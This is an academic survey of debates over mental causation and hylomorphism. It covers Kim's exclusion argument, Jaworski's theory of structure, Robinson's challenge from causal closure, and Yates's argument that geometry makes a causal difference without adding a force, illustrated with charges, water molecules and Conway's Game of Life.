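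Cole suspects that Jaworski leaves these questions open because he wants to stay neutral about causal closure, and thinks he has to choose. Seager thinks he has in effect already chosen. Given what Jaworski concedes about physical laws and necessitation, closure seems to Seager to follow. Strictly, it follows only if the laws are deterministic. If they leave some outcomes to chance, an event could break no law and still lack a sufficient physical cause. But Jaworski does not rest his case on chance, so Seager has reason to wonder whether rational causes are more than an explanatory gloss on physical processes that do all the work. (Howard Robinson, whose argument Pinheiro da Silva (2023), in *A Hole Without the Whole*, reconstructs, draws a similar conclusion about structure in general.)

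### Does the physical cause explain the action?

Jaworski discusses a related objection in The Brains Blog's *Hylomorphism and the Problem of Mental Causation (Part 2)*. It has three premises:

1. If hylomorphism is true, lower-level physical conditions necessitate all of a person's intentional actions.
2. If such conditions necessitate the actions, they are what explains them.
3. If they are what explains the actions, the person's thoughts, feelings and perceptions do not explain them.

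It follows that if hylomorphism is true, nobody's thoughts explain what they do. Jaworski accepts the first premise because of his embodiment thesis.

Jaworski rejects the second premise because one property can necessitate another without explaining it. Physical properties necessitate mental ones if, necessarily, anything with a mental property F has some physical property G such that, necessarily, anything with G has F. This definition doesn't require that anything has F because it has G. Suppose God had decreed that a certain brain state and thirst go together in every possible world. The brain state would then necessitate thirst, but God's decree would explain why they went together. Similarly, given the position of the sun, the length of a flagpole's shadow fixes the pole's height but doesn't explain it. Jaworski counts the distinction between necessitation and explanation among the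 best-established results in the philosophy of mind, and he credits Kim, among others, with establishing it.

Jaworski grants that physical conditions explain an action in one sense. A description of the subsystems whose activities a person can organise explains how the action can occur. The person's reasons explain why they organised those activities in this way on this occasion. If "explain" in the second and third premises refers only to mechanisms, Jaworski accepts both premises. But then the conclusion is only that Anna's thirst does not explain the mechanism by which her finger moved, and no hylomorphist claims that it does.

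This is a good reply to the objection as stated, but it is less effective against Kim's original argument, which Kim can state without the word "explain". Step 4 concerns an earlier physical cause that is sufficient for a later physical event, and such a cause does more than make the event possible. A physiologist who follows the signals from Anna's cortex to her hand can say why her finger moved at that moment, as well as how fingers are able to move. So Jaworski cannot leave all the why-questions to psychology. He could answer that the physiologist has explained why the finger moved but not why Anna switched on the kettle. That may well be true, but Kim only needs the finger's movement to have a sufficient physical cause.

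### What makes two forms of causation different?

The idea that psychologists and physiologists might be describing different causes predates Jaworski. In the 1990s, Tyler Burge argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to materialist metaphysics and too little to how scientists explain things. Delić (2019) sets out Burge's case in *Burge on Mental Causation*.

Burge begins by denying that each mental event is identical with some physical event. He imagines two people who are physically identical but live in different surroundings. One has grown up with aluminium, and the other with twalum, a different metal that neither could tell from aluminium. The first person's thoughts are about aluminium and the second's are about twalum, although their brains are in the same state. Davidson objected that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet each case of sunburn is just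 a state of someone's skin. Burge answered that doctors can identify sunburn from the skin alone, whereas psychologists have no systematic way to identify a thought except by its content. This answer is a better argument that psychologists don't need to assume that mental events are identical with physical events than that the assumption is false.

Burge also thinks that an event's causal powers depend on the patterns of cause and effect to which events of its kind belong, and that different sciences describe different patterns. Physicists can describe theirs using only physical properties, but psychologists need mental properties to describe the pattern that leads from wanting tea to making it. Anyone who says that only the physical properties matter would have to show that psychological explanations are not causal, or that they describe nothing real, and Burge thinks nobody has. He suspects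 that philosophers worry about competition because they picture a mental cause as giving its effect an extra "bump", as one billiard ball does to another. If every cause had to transfer energy or exert a force, Anna's thirst would have to interfere with her neurons or do nothing, but whether mental causes work like that is part of the dispute.

Kim objected that the task is "to make our metaphysics consistent with mental causation", and that nobody was proposing to give up ordinary explanations for the sake of a metaphysical principle. Delić similarly argues that if psychological and physical explanations do not interfere with each other, physical causation need not exclude mental causation, but this does not show that the two are compatible. To show that, Burge would need an account of what mental causation is. The complaint seems fair, although Burge has shifted some of the burden of proof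 onto those who assume that all causes work by physical impact.

Burge hinted that mental and physical causation are different forms of causation that do not compete. In *Hylomorphism, Explanatory Practice, and the Problem of Mental Causation* (2020), Jaworski tries to develop this view. He asks what it means for there to be different forms of causation, how to identify them and tell them apart, and what ensures that the mental and physical forms do not compete. His answers all rely on the claim that structure is a basic principle both of what exists and of how to explain it.

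Jaworski holds that we identify causes by looking at explanations. "Socrates died because he drank the hemlock" means much the same as "Drinking the hemlock caused Socrates' death". Cole notes that hylomorphists need not accept such a close link, and some good explanations are not causal. Xanthippe became a widow because Socrates died, but, as Kim himself once argued, his death did not cause her widowhood in the way that the hemlock caused his death. Jaworski therefore needs more than the fact that reasons explain actions to show that reasons cause them.

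On Jaworski's account of structure, a rationalising cause is a way of organising things, and a trigger is one of the things organised. The two would differ even if there were no psychologists or physiologists to describe them, so Jaworski goes beyond Burge, who pointed to a difference between explanations. It is also easy to see why an organisation would not compete with what it organises. The word "tea" depends on both its three letters and their order, because neither could make the word alone.

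Kim's base, however, corresponds to the letters in their order. The letters alone are not sufficient for "tea", since they also spell "eat", but the letters in the right order are. Cole makes a parallel point about triggers, which seem to include the whole coordinated sequence of neural events behind a throw. If Jaworski counts only the individual firings as triggers, without their timing and connections, they do not compete with the pitcher's intention, but they are not sufficient for the throw either. If he includes the timing and connections, the triggers look sufficient, and the intention seems to add nothing.

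Jaworski's best answer is probably that the intention adds the coordination itself, and that Kim includes this coordination in the base without justification. That answer works only if the coordination is more than a relation between neurons, which Jaworski has yet to show. Norris (2019), in *Hylomorphism and the mind-body relation*, compares Jaworski's theory with its physicalist rivals and reaches a similar verdict. Norris thinks the theory deserves to be taken as seriously as they are, but that its merits ultimately depend on whether Jaworski can defend his realism about structures.

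### Causes that are not earlier events

Jaworski still describes neural events as triggers, so he keeps part of Kim's picture, in which one event brings about a later one. Some other Aristotelians reject that picture altogether. Nolan (2023), in *Efficient Explanations*, calls it the "events-pair" view of causation and finds it in both Kim and Thomas Kroedel, who defends mental causation by appealing to what would have happened without the mental cause.

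Nolan prefers to think of causation as a single process in which things exercise their powers. When salt dissolves in water, the water is dissolving the salt for exactly as long as the salt is dissolving, so these are not two successive events. Taking the salt out can interrupt the process. Neither the water nor the salt is the whole cause, and Nolan similarly takes a mental cause to be one part of the sufficient cause of a bodily movement. Kim dismisses difference-making accounts for making causation too weak, but he could not dismiss Nolan's view for that reason, because Nolan agrees with him that causes produce their effects.

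On this view the comparison with the drunk driver works, because Anna's thirst and her neural activity are both partial causes. Whether the view conflicts with causal closure depends on how closure is worded. Nolan points out that Kim, in his 2005 book, says only that a physical event with a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time. A partial physical cause would satisfy this. In a later statement, which Cole quotes, Kim requires a *sufficient* physical cause, and then Nolan's solution conflicts with closure. But Kim can hardly return to the weaker wording, since a partial physical cause allows for a mental one as well.

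The possibility of interruption is also a problem for step 4. If something could always intervene between B1 and B2, then B1 alone does not guarantee B2. Kim could respond by enlarging B1 to include everything nearby that might interfere. B1 would then be far bigger than anything a physiologist would call the cause of a finger movement, but still entirely physical. He could also accept that causation is a continuous process, describe the process in Anna's brain and arm in physical terms from beginning to end, and ask what her thirst adds at any point.

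Cole goes back to Aristotle's own pluralism, which distinguishes four causes. For a house, the bricks are the material cause, the arrangement that makes them a house is the formal cause, the builder is the efficient cause, and shelter, the house's purpose, is the final cause. The bricks and the builder both cause the house without overdetermining it. Cole argues that each cause answers a different question and does something the others cannot, and that in certain cases each requires the others. He hopes this will explain how rationalising causes and triggers are related, which Jaworski leaves unclear. But he thinks the solution works only if causal closure is false. He draws on Helen Steward and Nancy Cartwright to argue that closure lacks good support, while conceding that none of their arguments is definitive.

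Another Aristotelian proposal, called substance causation, is that Anna herself, and not an event in her, causes her finger to move. Critics doubt that this fits a naturalistic view of the world and that it explains much, and Breidenbach and Sadasivan (2025) discuss the gaps that remain in the Aristotelian reply to them. Janice Breidenbach says in her chapter of *Neo-Aristotelian Perspectives on Contemporary Science*, edited by Simpson, Koons and Teh, that a successful account has to satisfy people with opposite worries. Followers of Davidson complain that "Anna did it" merely restates what needed explaining, while some believers in agent causation fear that if events can explain the movement too, Anna will no longer be its cause.

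Jaworski can reply to Davidson's followers that "Anna moved her finger by coordinating her nerves and muscles" is more informative than "Anna did it". The worry about events is harder to answer, because it is Kim's exclusion problem applied to Anna rather than to her thirst. If the events in her nervous system were sufficient to move her finger, it is not clear what Anna herself contributed.

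## Does structure do any work if physics settles where matter goes?

Howard Robinson, a dualist about the mind, thinks that a hylomorphist who accepts causal closure has no good answer to this question. In papers from 2014 and 2021, he argues that Jaworski and other modern hylomorphists want structure to be a real cause and physics to account for every movement of matter, but cannot have both.

### Robinson's argument

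Whereas Kim starts with two causes competing for one effect, Robinson starts with matter in general and asks what moves it. In *Hylomorphism and the causal closure of the physical* (2026), Pinheiro da Silva reconstructs his reasoning, which in plain terms goes like this:

1. If causal closure holds, all forces act at the bottom level, among the smallest physical things.
2. Those forces completely explain where matter goes.
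3. So structure adds no force that helps to move matter.
4. Structure could be a cause only by adding such a force.
5. So structure is not a cause.
6. Only things with causal power are part of physical reality.
7. So structure is not part of physical reality. It is at most a useful way of describing particles.

Step 6 is the Eleatic Principle, which Jaworski accepts. He also insists that structure is real, so if the other steps hold, he contradicts himself.

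Robinson never defines closure, so Pinheiro da Silva has to infer his meaning from the consequences Robinson draws. Robinson thinks closure implies, for example, that basic physics applies to an electron inside a complex structure just as it applies to an electron on its own, and that there is a complete bottom-up explanation of where every particle ends up. This is microphysical closure, the principle that the smallest physical parts and their laws completely determine and explain every physical event. Unlike Robinson's principle, Kim's weaker one, taken alone, allows the sufficient physical cause of an event to be something large, like the shape of a haemoglobin molecule.

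Step 4 plays the same role in Robinson's argument as the exclusion principle does in Kim's. If structure pushed matter along exactly the path that the basic forces would have sent it down anyway, then by step 4 the push would not count as causing anything, because nothing would depend on it. But step 4 also rules out any cause that is not a force, and Robinson needs an argument for that. Pinheiro da Silva thinks that steps 2 and 4 are both false. He also admits that the argument can look question-begging, since anyone who assumes that only basic particles cause anything will conclude that forms don't. Robinson replies that the assumption comes from science. He says a hylomorphist is free to reject it, but the resulting theory "will not fit nature as we now understand it".

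Robinson's 2014 paper also contains an argument that does not mention forces, which Pinheiro da Silva quotes in his earlier thesis. Robinson grants that most sciences need the concept of structure, and he sees the appeal of treating whatever a valid explanation needs as real. But he thinks that the concept applies as soon as the elements are in the right places and affect one another in the right ways, and that one can specify those places and effects without mentioning structure. The structure of a cell would then be nothing more than its molecules and their relations. Pinheiro da Silva points out that one could accept all of this and still call structures real, as believers in weak emergence do. That seems right, and it makes step 7 look too strong. But it does little to help a hylomorphist, because a weakly emergent structure adds no powers of its own.

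### What Jaworski concedes

Jaworski himself accepts much of what Robinson's argument requires. Simpson quotes a 2011 book in which Jaworski allows that all forces operate at a fundamental physical level, denies that organisms have "force-generating properties" that would change how matter flows through them, and says that hylomorphists "cannot reject" closure. He therefore took a position on closure in 2011, though Cole suspected him of wanting to stay neutral. He also rejects top-down causation, in which a whole affects what its parts do, and considers it an advantage of his theory that it doesn't require such causation.

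Jaworski has a respectable motive, which is to agree with the biologist Ernst Mayr on two points. In *Hylomorphism and Resurrection*, Jaworski (2013) quotes Mayr, who wrote that modern biologists reject vital forces of every kind and accept that all processes in organisms obey physical laws. Mayr nevertheless thought that the physical sciences lack the means to explain complex living systems.

To show how both could be true, Jaworski imagines a super-physicist who knows everything about the fundamental physical things in the universe, including their properties, relations and laws, but has no concept of life, perception, desire or money. When it considers the place where Godehard is standing, it recognises only a "continuous curtain" of particles or stuff and does not distinguish him from the surrounding air. Simpson reports a version from Jaworski's later book in which the super-physicist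 could tell us where all the matter ends up, but its description would still leave out the difference between the living and the nonliving. Jaworski says that if physicalism is true, the description leaves out nothing.

A physicalist does not have to accept that last claim. Suppose a child has laid out some pebbles on a beach in a spiral, and someone with no concept of a spiral records the position of every pebble. That person will not note that there is a spiral. Nobody would conclude that the spiral is an extra ingredient of the beach, because the person could find it in the same record after learning the concept. The super-physicist likewise knows how Godehard's particles bond with one another and how densely they fill the space, and Godehard is very unlike air in both respects. If the super-physicist learned what a living thing is, it could presumably pick him out. Jaworski accepts that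 the physical facts necessitate all the others, so he can hardly object that the super-physicist's knowledge leaves open whether Godehard is alive.

Jaworski could have kept his super-physicist and still rejected step 2 of Robinson's argument. Step 2 requires that the basic forces explain where matter goes, but a being that knows everything would know where each particle ends up even if nothing determined that it should go there, just as a historian can know who won a lottery. On Pinheiro da Silva's reading, Jaworski gives up this option by suggesting that microphysical laws settle all motion of matter. Pinheiro da Silva concludes that Jaworski holds three theses that do not fit together: a strict version of closure, the rejection of top-down causation, and the claim that organisms have irreducible causal powers.

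### From explanations to causes

Jaworski denies step 4. He thinks something can be a cause without adding a force, as Anna's thirst is when it rationalises what she does. Simpson says this answer depends on a single inference, from Jaworski's argument that we cannot replace explanations that mention structure or reasons to the conclusion that the causes they pick out are irreducible too.

Jaworski's fullest defence of the move starts from the variety of questions people ask. He suggests, with Aristotle, that a cause is what answers a certain kind of question. Bas van Fraassen noticed that someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam chose it over a papaya, or why he ate it instead of throwing it away. "How" questions vary too. Asked how Judith killed Holofernes, one person might describe her mood, another the poison, and another the way she seduced him. (In the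 Bible she cuts off his head.) Jaworski thinks we can start to list the kinds of cause by collecting such questions.

Explanations can differ because they answer different kinds of question, so their variety is compatible with there being several kinds of cause but does not establish that there are. Adam's hunger explains why he didn't throw the apple away, and his dislike of papayas explains why he chose the apple, but nobody thinks that hunger and dislike work by different kinds of causation. Judith's charm and her poison could likewise be stages in one ordinary sequence of events. Simpson adds that a physicalist may agree that biologists need the concept of structure, and even that structure is real. It does not follow that structure is a basic constituent of the world alongside physical matter, especially if it does not affect how matter moves.

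Jaworski's best reply is that his critics treat the sciences unequally. As Pinheiro da Silva reports, Jaworski complains that Robinson takes physicists' explanations to identify causes and everyone else's to be merely useful descriptions, without saying why. Pinheiro da Silva extends the complaint to physics itself, arguing that Robinson would have to treat even the proton as a useful description of quarks, although physicists only ever find quarks inside larger particles such as protons.

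This is a good reply to anyone who says that higher-level explanations never identify causes. If a doctor says that a blocked artery caused a heart attack, it would be perverse to answer that only particles cause things. But a physicalist can agree that the blocked artery is a cause, because it *is* a great many particles in a certain arrangement, and deny only that the doctor has found a further cause on top of the particles. Jaworski himself provides a reason for this denial. He grants that the basic forces settle where every particle goes, and nobody supposes that a person's reasons could do that by themselves.

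Jaworski also puts the burden of proof on his opponents, since the explanations of biologists and psychologists work well whether or not anyone can reduce them. This argument is fair if the dispute is about whether physicists could take over those explanations. But it does not put the burden on someone who accepts the explanations and doubts only that they reveal additional causes.

### A glider in the Game of Life

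To show that higher-level rules can be useful where lower-level rules settle everything, Simpson mentions the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, all the cells change together according to three rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
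- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The rules leave nothing to chance, and they refer to nothing bigger than a cell and its neighbours. Here are five live cells in an arrangement that people call a glider, with # for a live cell and a dot for a dead one:

```
Start      Step 1     Step 2     Step 3     Step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
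. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the live cell at the top and the one at the left end of the row of three die, because each has only one live neighbour. The other three live cells have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead cells have exactly three live neighbours and become live, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the row of three. The same counting gives the remaining steps. After four steps, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one further right.

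This gives us a higher-level rule that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps unless it meets something. Anyone who knows this rule can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right, without counting any cell's neighbours.

The glider has much in common with Jaworski's organisms. After eight steps it contains none of its original cells, so it keeps its shape through a complete change of materials, as Alice does. As with Godehard in the bag, what the parts can do depends on how they are arranged, since five live cells scattered far apart all die at the next step. And somebody who knew the cell rules but had no concept of a glider could predict the state of every cell at every later step without noticing that anything was travelling across the grid. Yet the glider never makes a cell live or die contrary to the cell rules.

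Gliders may still be real. Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life in 1991 to argue that patterns are real if recognising them lets us predict things with much less information. Jaworski takes Dennett to hold that we posit patterns purely for convenience, though Dennett called his position a mild realism. One can accept Dennett's position and still deny that gliders are causes in addition to cells.

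Jaworski could answer that a glider is like a table. In *Hylomorphism and Emergence* he follows van Inwagen in holding that we can explain everything that happens where a table is by appeal to its materials, so we don't need to believe in a further individual. We can do the same for the glider, because we can derive its rule in a few minutes by counting neighbours. The example would then show that an explanation can be useful without revealing an extra cause, but it would not show this about explanations that nobody could replace, which are the only kind Jaworski relies on.

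This reply weakens Simpson's example, but another example is harder to answer. People have built working computers inside the Game of Life out of gliders and other patterns. Suppose one of these computers is testing whether 91 is prime and stops because 7 divides 91. A list of live and dead cells would explain this less well, because a computer made of different patterns would also have stopped at 91. The explanation that 7 divides 91 seems no easier to replace than Jaworski's explanation that a person runs to stay fit, but the rules still settle the state of every cell.

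Jaworski might say that a computer has no reasons of its own, whereas a runner does, but he would still have to show that the runner's reasons contribute to what happens, not just to our understanding of it. He might also say that nobody has derived Alice's behaviour from her particles as we can derive a glider's from its cells. That is true, but by his own account this difference cannot affect where her particles go. A sceptic can therefore treat Alice as a pattern whose rule is too hard for us to derive.

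### Two sets of powers in one agent

Simpson also raises an objection about the unity of the agent. When Anna switches on the kettle, Jaworski has to say that the physical powers of her parts determine how her finger moves, while her mental powers determine that the movement is a rational action. Each set seems to be complete and to operate independently of the other, so it is hard to see how the two could combine in a single action by a single person.

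Parallelists believe that mind and body never affect each other but stay in step because God arranged it in advance. They can accept two complete sets of powers because they assign one to Anna's body and the other to her immaterial mind, but then two things act instead of one. Nonreductive physicalists instead say that Anna's mental powers are a subset of her physical ones. This keeps her a single individual, but it means that her mental powers add nothing to her physical ones. Jaworski wants Anna to be one individual whose mental powers are an addition, so he cannot use either explanation.

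Jaworski can reply by appealing to the embodiment thesis. Leibniz compared the mind and the body to two clocks that always agree because their maker built them so well. Jaworski can say that there is only one clock, because Anna's wanting tea consists of the coordinated activity of her parts and surroundings. Her desire therefore cannot fail to match what her body does, and God does not have to synchronise them. Jaworski can also deny that her mental powers are complete, since he has said that thoughts are not standalone causes.

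This rules out the idea that Anna is two things that happen to agree, but it does not deal with the physical powers. If those powers are complete, they suffice for the movement of her finger, and her mental powers look like the physicalist's subset of them. If they are incomplete, Jaworski must withdraw his concession about closure.

The phrase "consists of" raises a further difficulty. If wanting tea is just the coordinated activity of Anna's parts and surroundings, physicalists can agree. If it is something more, we need to know why it always accompanies that activity. Seager notes that Jaworski is open to brute necessities, which are absolutely necessary connections that nothing further explains. A brute necessity tying Anna's desires to her neurons would play the same role as God's arrangement while explaining even less.

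Simpson thinks Jaworski needs to explain how higher-level and lower-level powers complete one another in producing a single action. But Jaworski holds that the matter in an organism has the same powers to move things that it has anywhere else, and Simpson thinks this makes such an explanation impossible.

### What a hylomorphist can still deny

Robinson (2025), in *Middle-sized Objects, Hylomorphism and Transubstantiation*, doubts that earlier hylomorphists would have accepted Jaworski's way of reconciling hylomorphism with physics, in which efficient and perhaps material causes account for the motion of matter, while form and purpose answer other questions. Robinson argues that Aristotle and Aquinas thought matter's motion itself required all four causes. On this reading, the spine needed a form because a single long bone breaking up in the womb could not have produced it, while rain did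 not need one because the rise and fall of water could be explained mechanically. Robinson then asks what a form could do to unify an organism if the organism's parts would cooperate in exactly the same way without it.

Jaworski can say that the parts work together only when an individual is structuring them. But Robinson will ask whether the forces between the parts already explain why they work together. If the forces do, calling the result a structure adds nothing to the explanation.

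A hylomorphist could argue that structure can be a cause without exerting a force. William Bechtel, a philosopher whom Jaworski quotes with approval, hints at this when he writes that psychologists study phenomena that determine the conditions under which lower-level components interact. Something can set conditions without exerting a force, so step 4 would be false. But step 2 would also have to be false, because if the basic forces completely explain where matter goes, they also explain how those conditions arose and what resulted from them. Pinheiro da Silva takes this approach and tries to keep a weaker form of closure.

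The other option is to deny that the powers the parts have on their own are enough for what they do inside a whole. Simpson takes this option, which Robinson calls a bold empirical claim. Even evidence that particles behave differently inside organisms might not establish it. In his 2014 paper, which Pinheiro da Silva quotes, Robinson observes that atoms might simply have the property of reacting differently to one another when grouped in certain ways. The atoms would then still have all the powers, including some they exercise only when grouped, and a hylomorphist would have to show that those powers belong to the whole.

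## Can structure make a difference without adding a force?

Robinson assumes that structure could be a cause only by adding a force of its own. David Yates, a philosopher at the University of Lisbon, thinks elementary physics contains a counterexample. When two charged particles push on a third, the third's acceleration depends partly on the angle between the two pushes, and an angle is not a force.

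In *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, Yates (2024) bases a reply to the exclusion argument on this example. He grants that everything consists entirely of physical particles and that only the fundamental forces can accelerate them, but argues that higher-level properties still have a causal role.

### Which version of closure causes the trouble?

Yates arranges closure principles in a ladder, where each rung keeps the rungs below it and adds a claim:

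1. Every physical event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
2. The physical properties of that cause give it all the powers it needs to bring about the event.
3. Its *basic* physical properties give it all those powers.
4. Properties do causal work only by giving things powers.

Rung 1 has a loophole that Rung 2 closes. Suppose a state of Anna's brain instantly gives rise to a nonphysical feeling, and the brain state and the feeling together move her finger. The brain state is sufficient for the movement because it guarantees the feeling, but the feeling still supplies one of the powers that move her finger.

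Rung 3 also rules out powers that come only from large-scale physical properties, such as patterns of neural firing. A physical property is basic, in Yates's sense, if nothing has it in virtue of having other physical properties. His examples include electric charge, spin and the spatial relations between particles. If rung 3 is true, basic physical properties supply every power required for someone to raise a glass of wine.

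If rung 4 were also true, a full explanation of any physical event would have to mention only basic physical properties. Yates accepts the first three rungs and rejects the fourth. He doesn't mind if readers find rung 3 too strong to be true, because the weaker principles leave at least as much room for higher-level causes.

He suspects that Kim has something like rung 4 in mind when he says that closure leaves higher-level properties no causal work to do. He may be right about Kim's motives, but Kim's argument relies only on a sufficient physical cause and the exclusion principle. So rejecting rung 4 helps against Kim only if it also gives us reason to doubt that one sufficient cause excludes others.

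### Two charges and an angle

Imagine two equal positive charges at the same distance from a point X. Each produces an electric field at X, which would push a positive particle there directly away from that charge. The strength of each field depends on the size of the charge and its distance from X. Let each field have strength 1.

The total is 2 only when the fields point in the same direction. Physicists combine them with the parallelogram rule, which treats the two fields as sides of a parallelogram and the total as its diagonal. If θ is the angle between the fields, the total strength is √(2 + 2 cos θ), which is about 1.73 at 60 degrees and exactly 1 at 120 degrees.

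If one of the charges moves round a circle centred on X until the angle between the two charges at X has grown from 60 degrees to 120, both are still as far from X as they were before, and each still produces a field of strength 1 there. But a particle at X would accelerate only about 58 per cent as fast. The acceleration changes without any new kind of force or any change in the strength of the existing forces.

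Yates treats the distances as basic and the angle as a higher-level property that depends on them. Many sets of distances give the same angle. For example, moving a charge straight outwards from X weakens its field but does not change the angle. So the angle is multiply realisable, as the shape of haemoglobin is.

Yates explains what the angle does using the idea of a manifestation condition, something that has to be in place for a power to be exercised. A knife has the power to cut butter, but it cuts only when it touches the butter in the right way. Likewise, he says, the two charges get all their powers from their basic physical properties, but the geometry of their arrangement is one of the conditions on how those powers manifest. If so, rung 3 can stay but rung 4 is false, because geometry makes a causal difference without giving anything a power.

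He used to think that geometry does supply powers, though only conditional ones. Being knife-shaped, for instance, gives a thing the power to cut butter if it is also hard. On that view rung 3 is false. He changed his mind because charge and geometry seem to contribute differently. All charged particles share certain powers whatever their arrangement, but three pebbles that form the same triangle as the charges and X do not thereby share any power with them.

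One might object that a condition is not a cause, since the knife, not its contact with the butter, does the cutting. Yates replies that the geometry still helps to determine how the particle moves, whether or not we call this causal work. This is a good answer to Robinson, whose argument requires that only forces make a difference to where matter goes. It is less clear that it answers Kim, who can ask whether the angle makes any difference that the distances do not.

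### Can one do without the angle?

We can use the law of cosines to replace the angle in the formula with distances. Let *a* and *b* be the distances from the two charges to X, and let *d* be the distance between the charges. Then cos θ = (*a*² + *b*² − *d*²) / 2*ab*. In the example *a* and *b* are equal, so the total field is √(4 − *d*²/*a*²).

| Distance between the charges | Angle at X | Total field |
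|---|---|---|
| *a* | 60° | 1.73 |
| 1.41*a* | 90° | 1.41 |
| 1.73*a* | 120° | 1 |
| 2*a* | 180° | 0 |

Anyone who knows the first column can calculate the third without measuring an angle. If the distances are basic and suffice for the calculation, the angle seems to be only a convenient shorthand.

Yates anticipates part of this. He agrees that sliding the charge round its circle changes one basic property, the distance *d*. But he points out that nothing special about the new value of *d* explains the new field. The change in *d* matters only because *a* and *b* stay the same and the three distances together fix an angle. This is true, but Kim's base always contained all three distances, so Kim does not have to pick out *d* as the cause.

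Yates (2016), in *Demystifying emergence*, deals more directly with the algebra, using a water molecule. The oxygen atom attracts the electrons it shares with each hydrogen atom, so each bond is slightly negative at the oxygen end. Chemists measure this imbalance as a dipole moment, which is about 1.5 debyes for each bond. The two bonds meet at 104.5 degrees, so the dipole moment of the whole molecule is 2 × 1.5 × cos 52.25°, or about 1.84 debyes. Carbon dioxide's two bonds also have dipole moments, but these point in opposite directions and cancel out. Because water has a dipole moment, its molecules turn to line up with an electric field, and microwave ovens heat food by making them do this repeatedly.

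He then calculates the same number from distances alone, again without using an angle. The hydrogen atoms are 1.58 bond lengths apart. Half of that is 0.79, so by Pythagoras's theorem the oxygen atom sits 0.61 bond lengths from the line between them. Each bond contributes 0.61 of its dipole moment to the total and the rest cancels, which also gives about 1.84.

But 0.61 is the cosine of half the bond angle. Yates concludes that the calculation still appeals to the molecule's geometry, only "under an alternative mode of presentation". The calculation works because the ratio of two lengths measures how far the two bonds point in the same direction. One can say the same about the charges, since *d*²/*a*² is another way of expressing the angle between the fields.

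This is a good reply to the charge that the angle is dispensable, but it may also help Kim. If the angle and the ratio of distances are the same thing under two descriptions, and the distances are basic, then a full basic description already contains the geometry, and Kim can include it in his relation R. Yates would answer that the angle is not identical with any particular set of distances, since many different sets produce it. That's true, but like Block's argument about rigidity, it leaves open whether the angle makes any causal contribution beyond that of the distances.

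A more interesting point in Yates's favour is that the charges seem to reverse the dependence found in most of Kim's cases. In those cases the higher-level property seems to get its influence from the lower-level one, as when Anna's thirst moves her finger because certain neurons fire. But the distance between the charges affects a particle at X only by way of the angle, and any other distances that gave the same angle and the same field strengths would have affected it equally. This is a reason to doubt that the higher-level property is the causally idle one, but not a reason to think that the distances were insufficient, and Yates agrees that the geometry follows from them.

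Yates considers a version of this worry. A water molecule has its geometry in virtue of its basic physical properties, and it has the power to line up with a field partly in virtue of its geometry. It seems to follow that it has the power in virtue of its basic properties, and that geometry is only an intermediary. Yates accepts that this follows in a sense, but says that "in virtue of" stands for different relations in the two premises. Atoms at certain distances realise a shape simply by meeting a mathematical specification, whereas a property that gives a thing a power affects what the thing is disposed to do. The basic properties therefore underlie the power without being solely responsible for it. Whether this reply is convincing depends on what one requires of a cause. If a sufficient cause leaves nothing for anything else to contribute, then an intermediary that it guarantees adds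 nothing. But that standard also implies that the middle domino in a row adds nothing to the fall of the last one, which it plainly helps to knock over.

But the domino falls after the push that started the row, while the angle exists at the same time as the distances. Kim could use that difference to argue that the angle is an aspect of the cause rather than a stage in how it works.

### How much of this is about higher levels?

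The example also relies on Yates's decision to treat distances as basic and angles as derived. Physicists usually describe a particle's position with a vector, which has a length and a direction, and an electric field has a direction too. One can add the two fields by adding their components along fixed axes, without using the angle between them. Yates could reply, as he does about water, that components are implicitly geometrical. That is true, but it may show only that basic physics is itself geometrical, in which case there is no influence from a higher level on a lower one.

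Yates credits Alastair Wilson with the objection that perhaps the charges alone explain why the particle accelerates, and geometry explains only why the charges explain it. The dynamics would then depend only on basic physics. Yates admits that he cannot refute this. His best argument is that nobody can predict the acceleration without geometry, and that it would be very odd if something were necessary for predicting an event but played no part in explaining it. Yet what we use to predict something need not explain it. We can work out a flagpole's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The analogy is imperfect, because there are other ways to find the flagpole's height, whereas every way of predicting the acceleration uses geometry in some form. Wilson's alternative is also strained in this case, because it would be perfectly ordinary to explain the particle's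 slow start by saying that two forces pushed it in different directions, and that explanation uses geometry.

Yates also considers why forces combine by the parallelogram rule, drawing on two possibilities that the philosopher of science Marc Lange distinguishes. The rule may be a by-product of the laws that govern forces, which would make it a coincidence that electric fields, heat flows and other quantities all obey it. Or it may follow from the symmetry of space, which has no preferred direction, in which case it would probably have held even if the force laws had been different. Yates's view is compatible with either. If the rule comes from the force laws, he says, downward causation is built into the fundamental laws. If it comes from space, then space gives geometry its role without exerting a force.

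Either answer makes the role of structure less mysterious than it is for Jaworski, who takes structure as primitive. But either answer also makes that role depend on charge or space, which are both basic physical things. A physicalist could accept nearly all of this and object only to calling it "downward causation".

### From geometry to form

In *Hylomorphism, Causal Closure, and the Fundamentality of the Familiar*, Yates (2022) applies the idea to hylomorphism. Koons and others defend staunch hylomorphism, the view that the form of a whole helps determine the identities and powers of its parts. This raises the problem Koons found in Rea's view, since it is hard to see how a horse could be fundamental if it exists in virtue of its parts.

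Yates distinguishes two ways of being fundamental. The horse exists in virtue of its parts, so it is not fundamental in the unqualified sense. But it has structural properties that place irreducible conditions on how the basic powers manifest, and he calls both the horse and these properties *causally* fundamental. His account requires no special powers of form and no breach of closure. Pinheiro da Silva reports that Yates developed it into a "geometric hylomorphism" in a 2026 chapter, *Hylomorphism, or Something Near Enough*.

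The proposal avoids the conflict with physics that Robinson saw in Jaworski, but it makes too many things causally fundamental. Any two charges have some geometry relative to any point, including two protons on opposite sides of the galaxy. After Godehard's accident, the particles in the bag are still at angles to one another, and those angles still affect how each particle moves. Geometry alone therefore cannot explain why the bag used to contain one individual and now contains none. Yates does suggest that structure helps determine the functions of the parts in a mechanism, and so in a sense what those parts are. That would distinguish a heart from a pile of heart cells, but also a working clock from a pile of cogs, and many hylomorphists deny that clocks have forms in the full sense.

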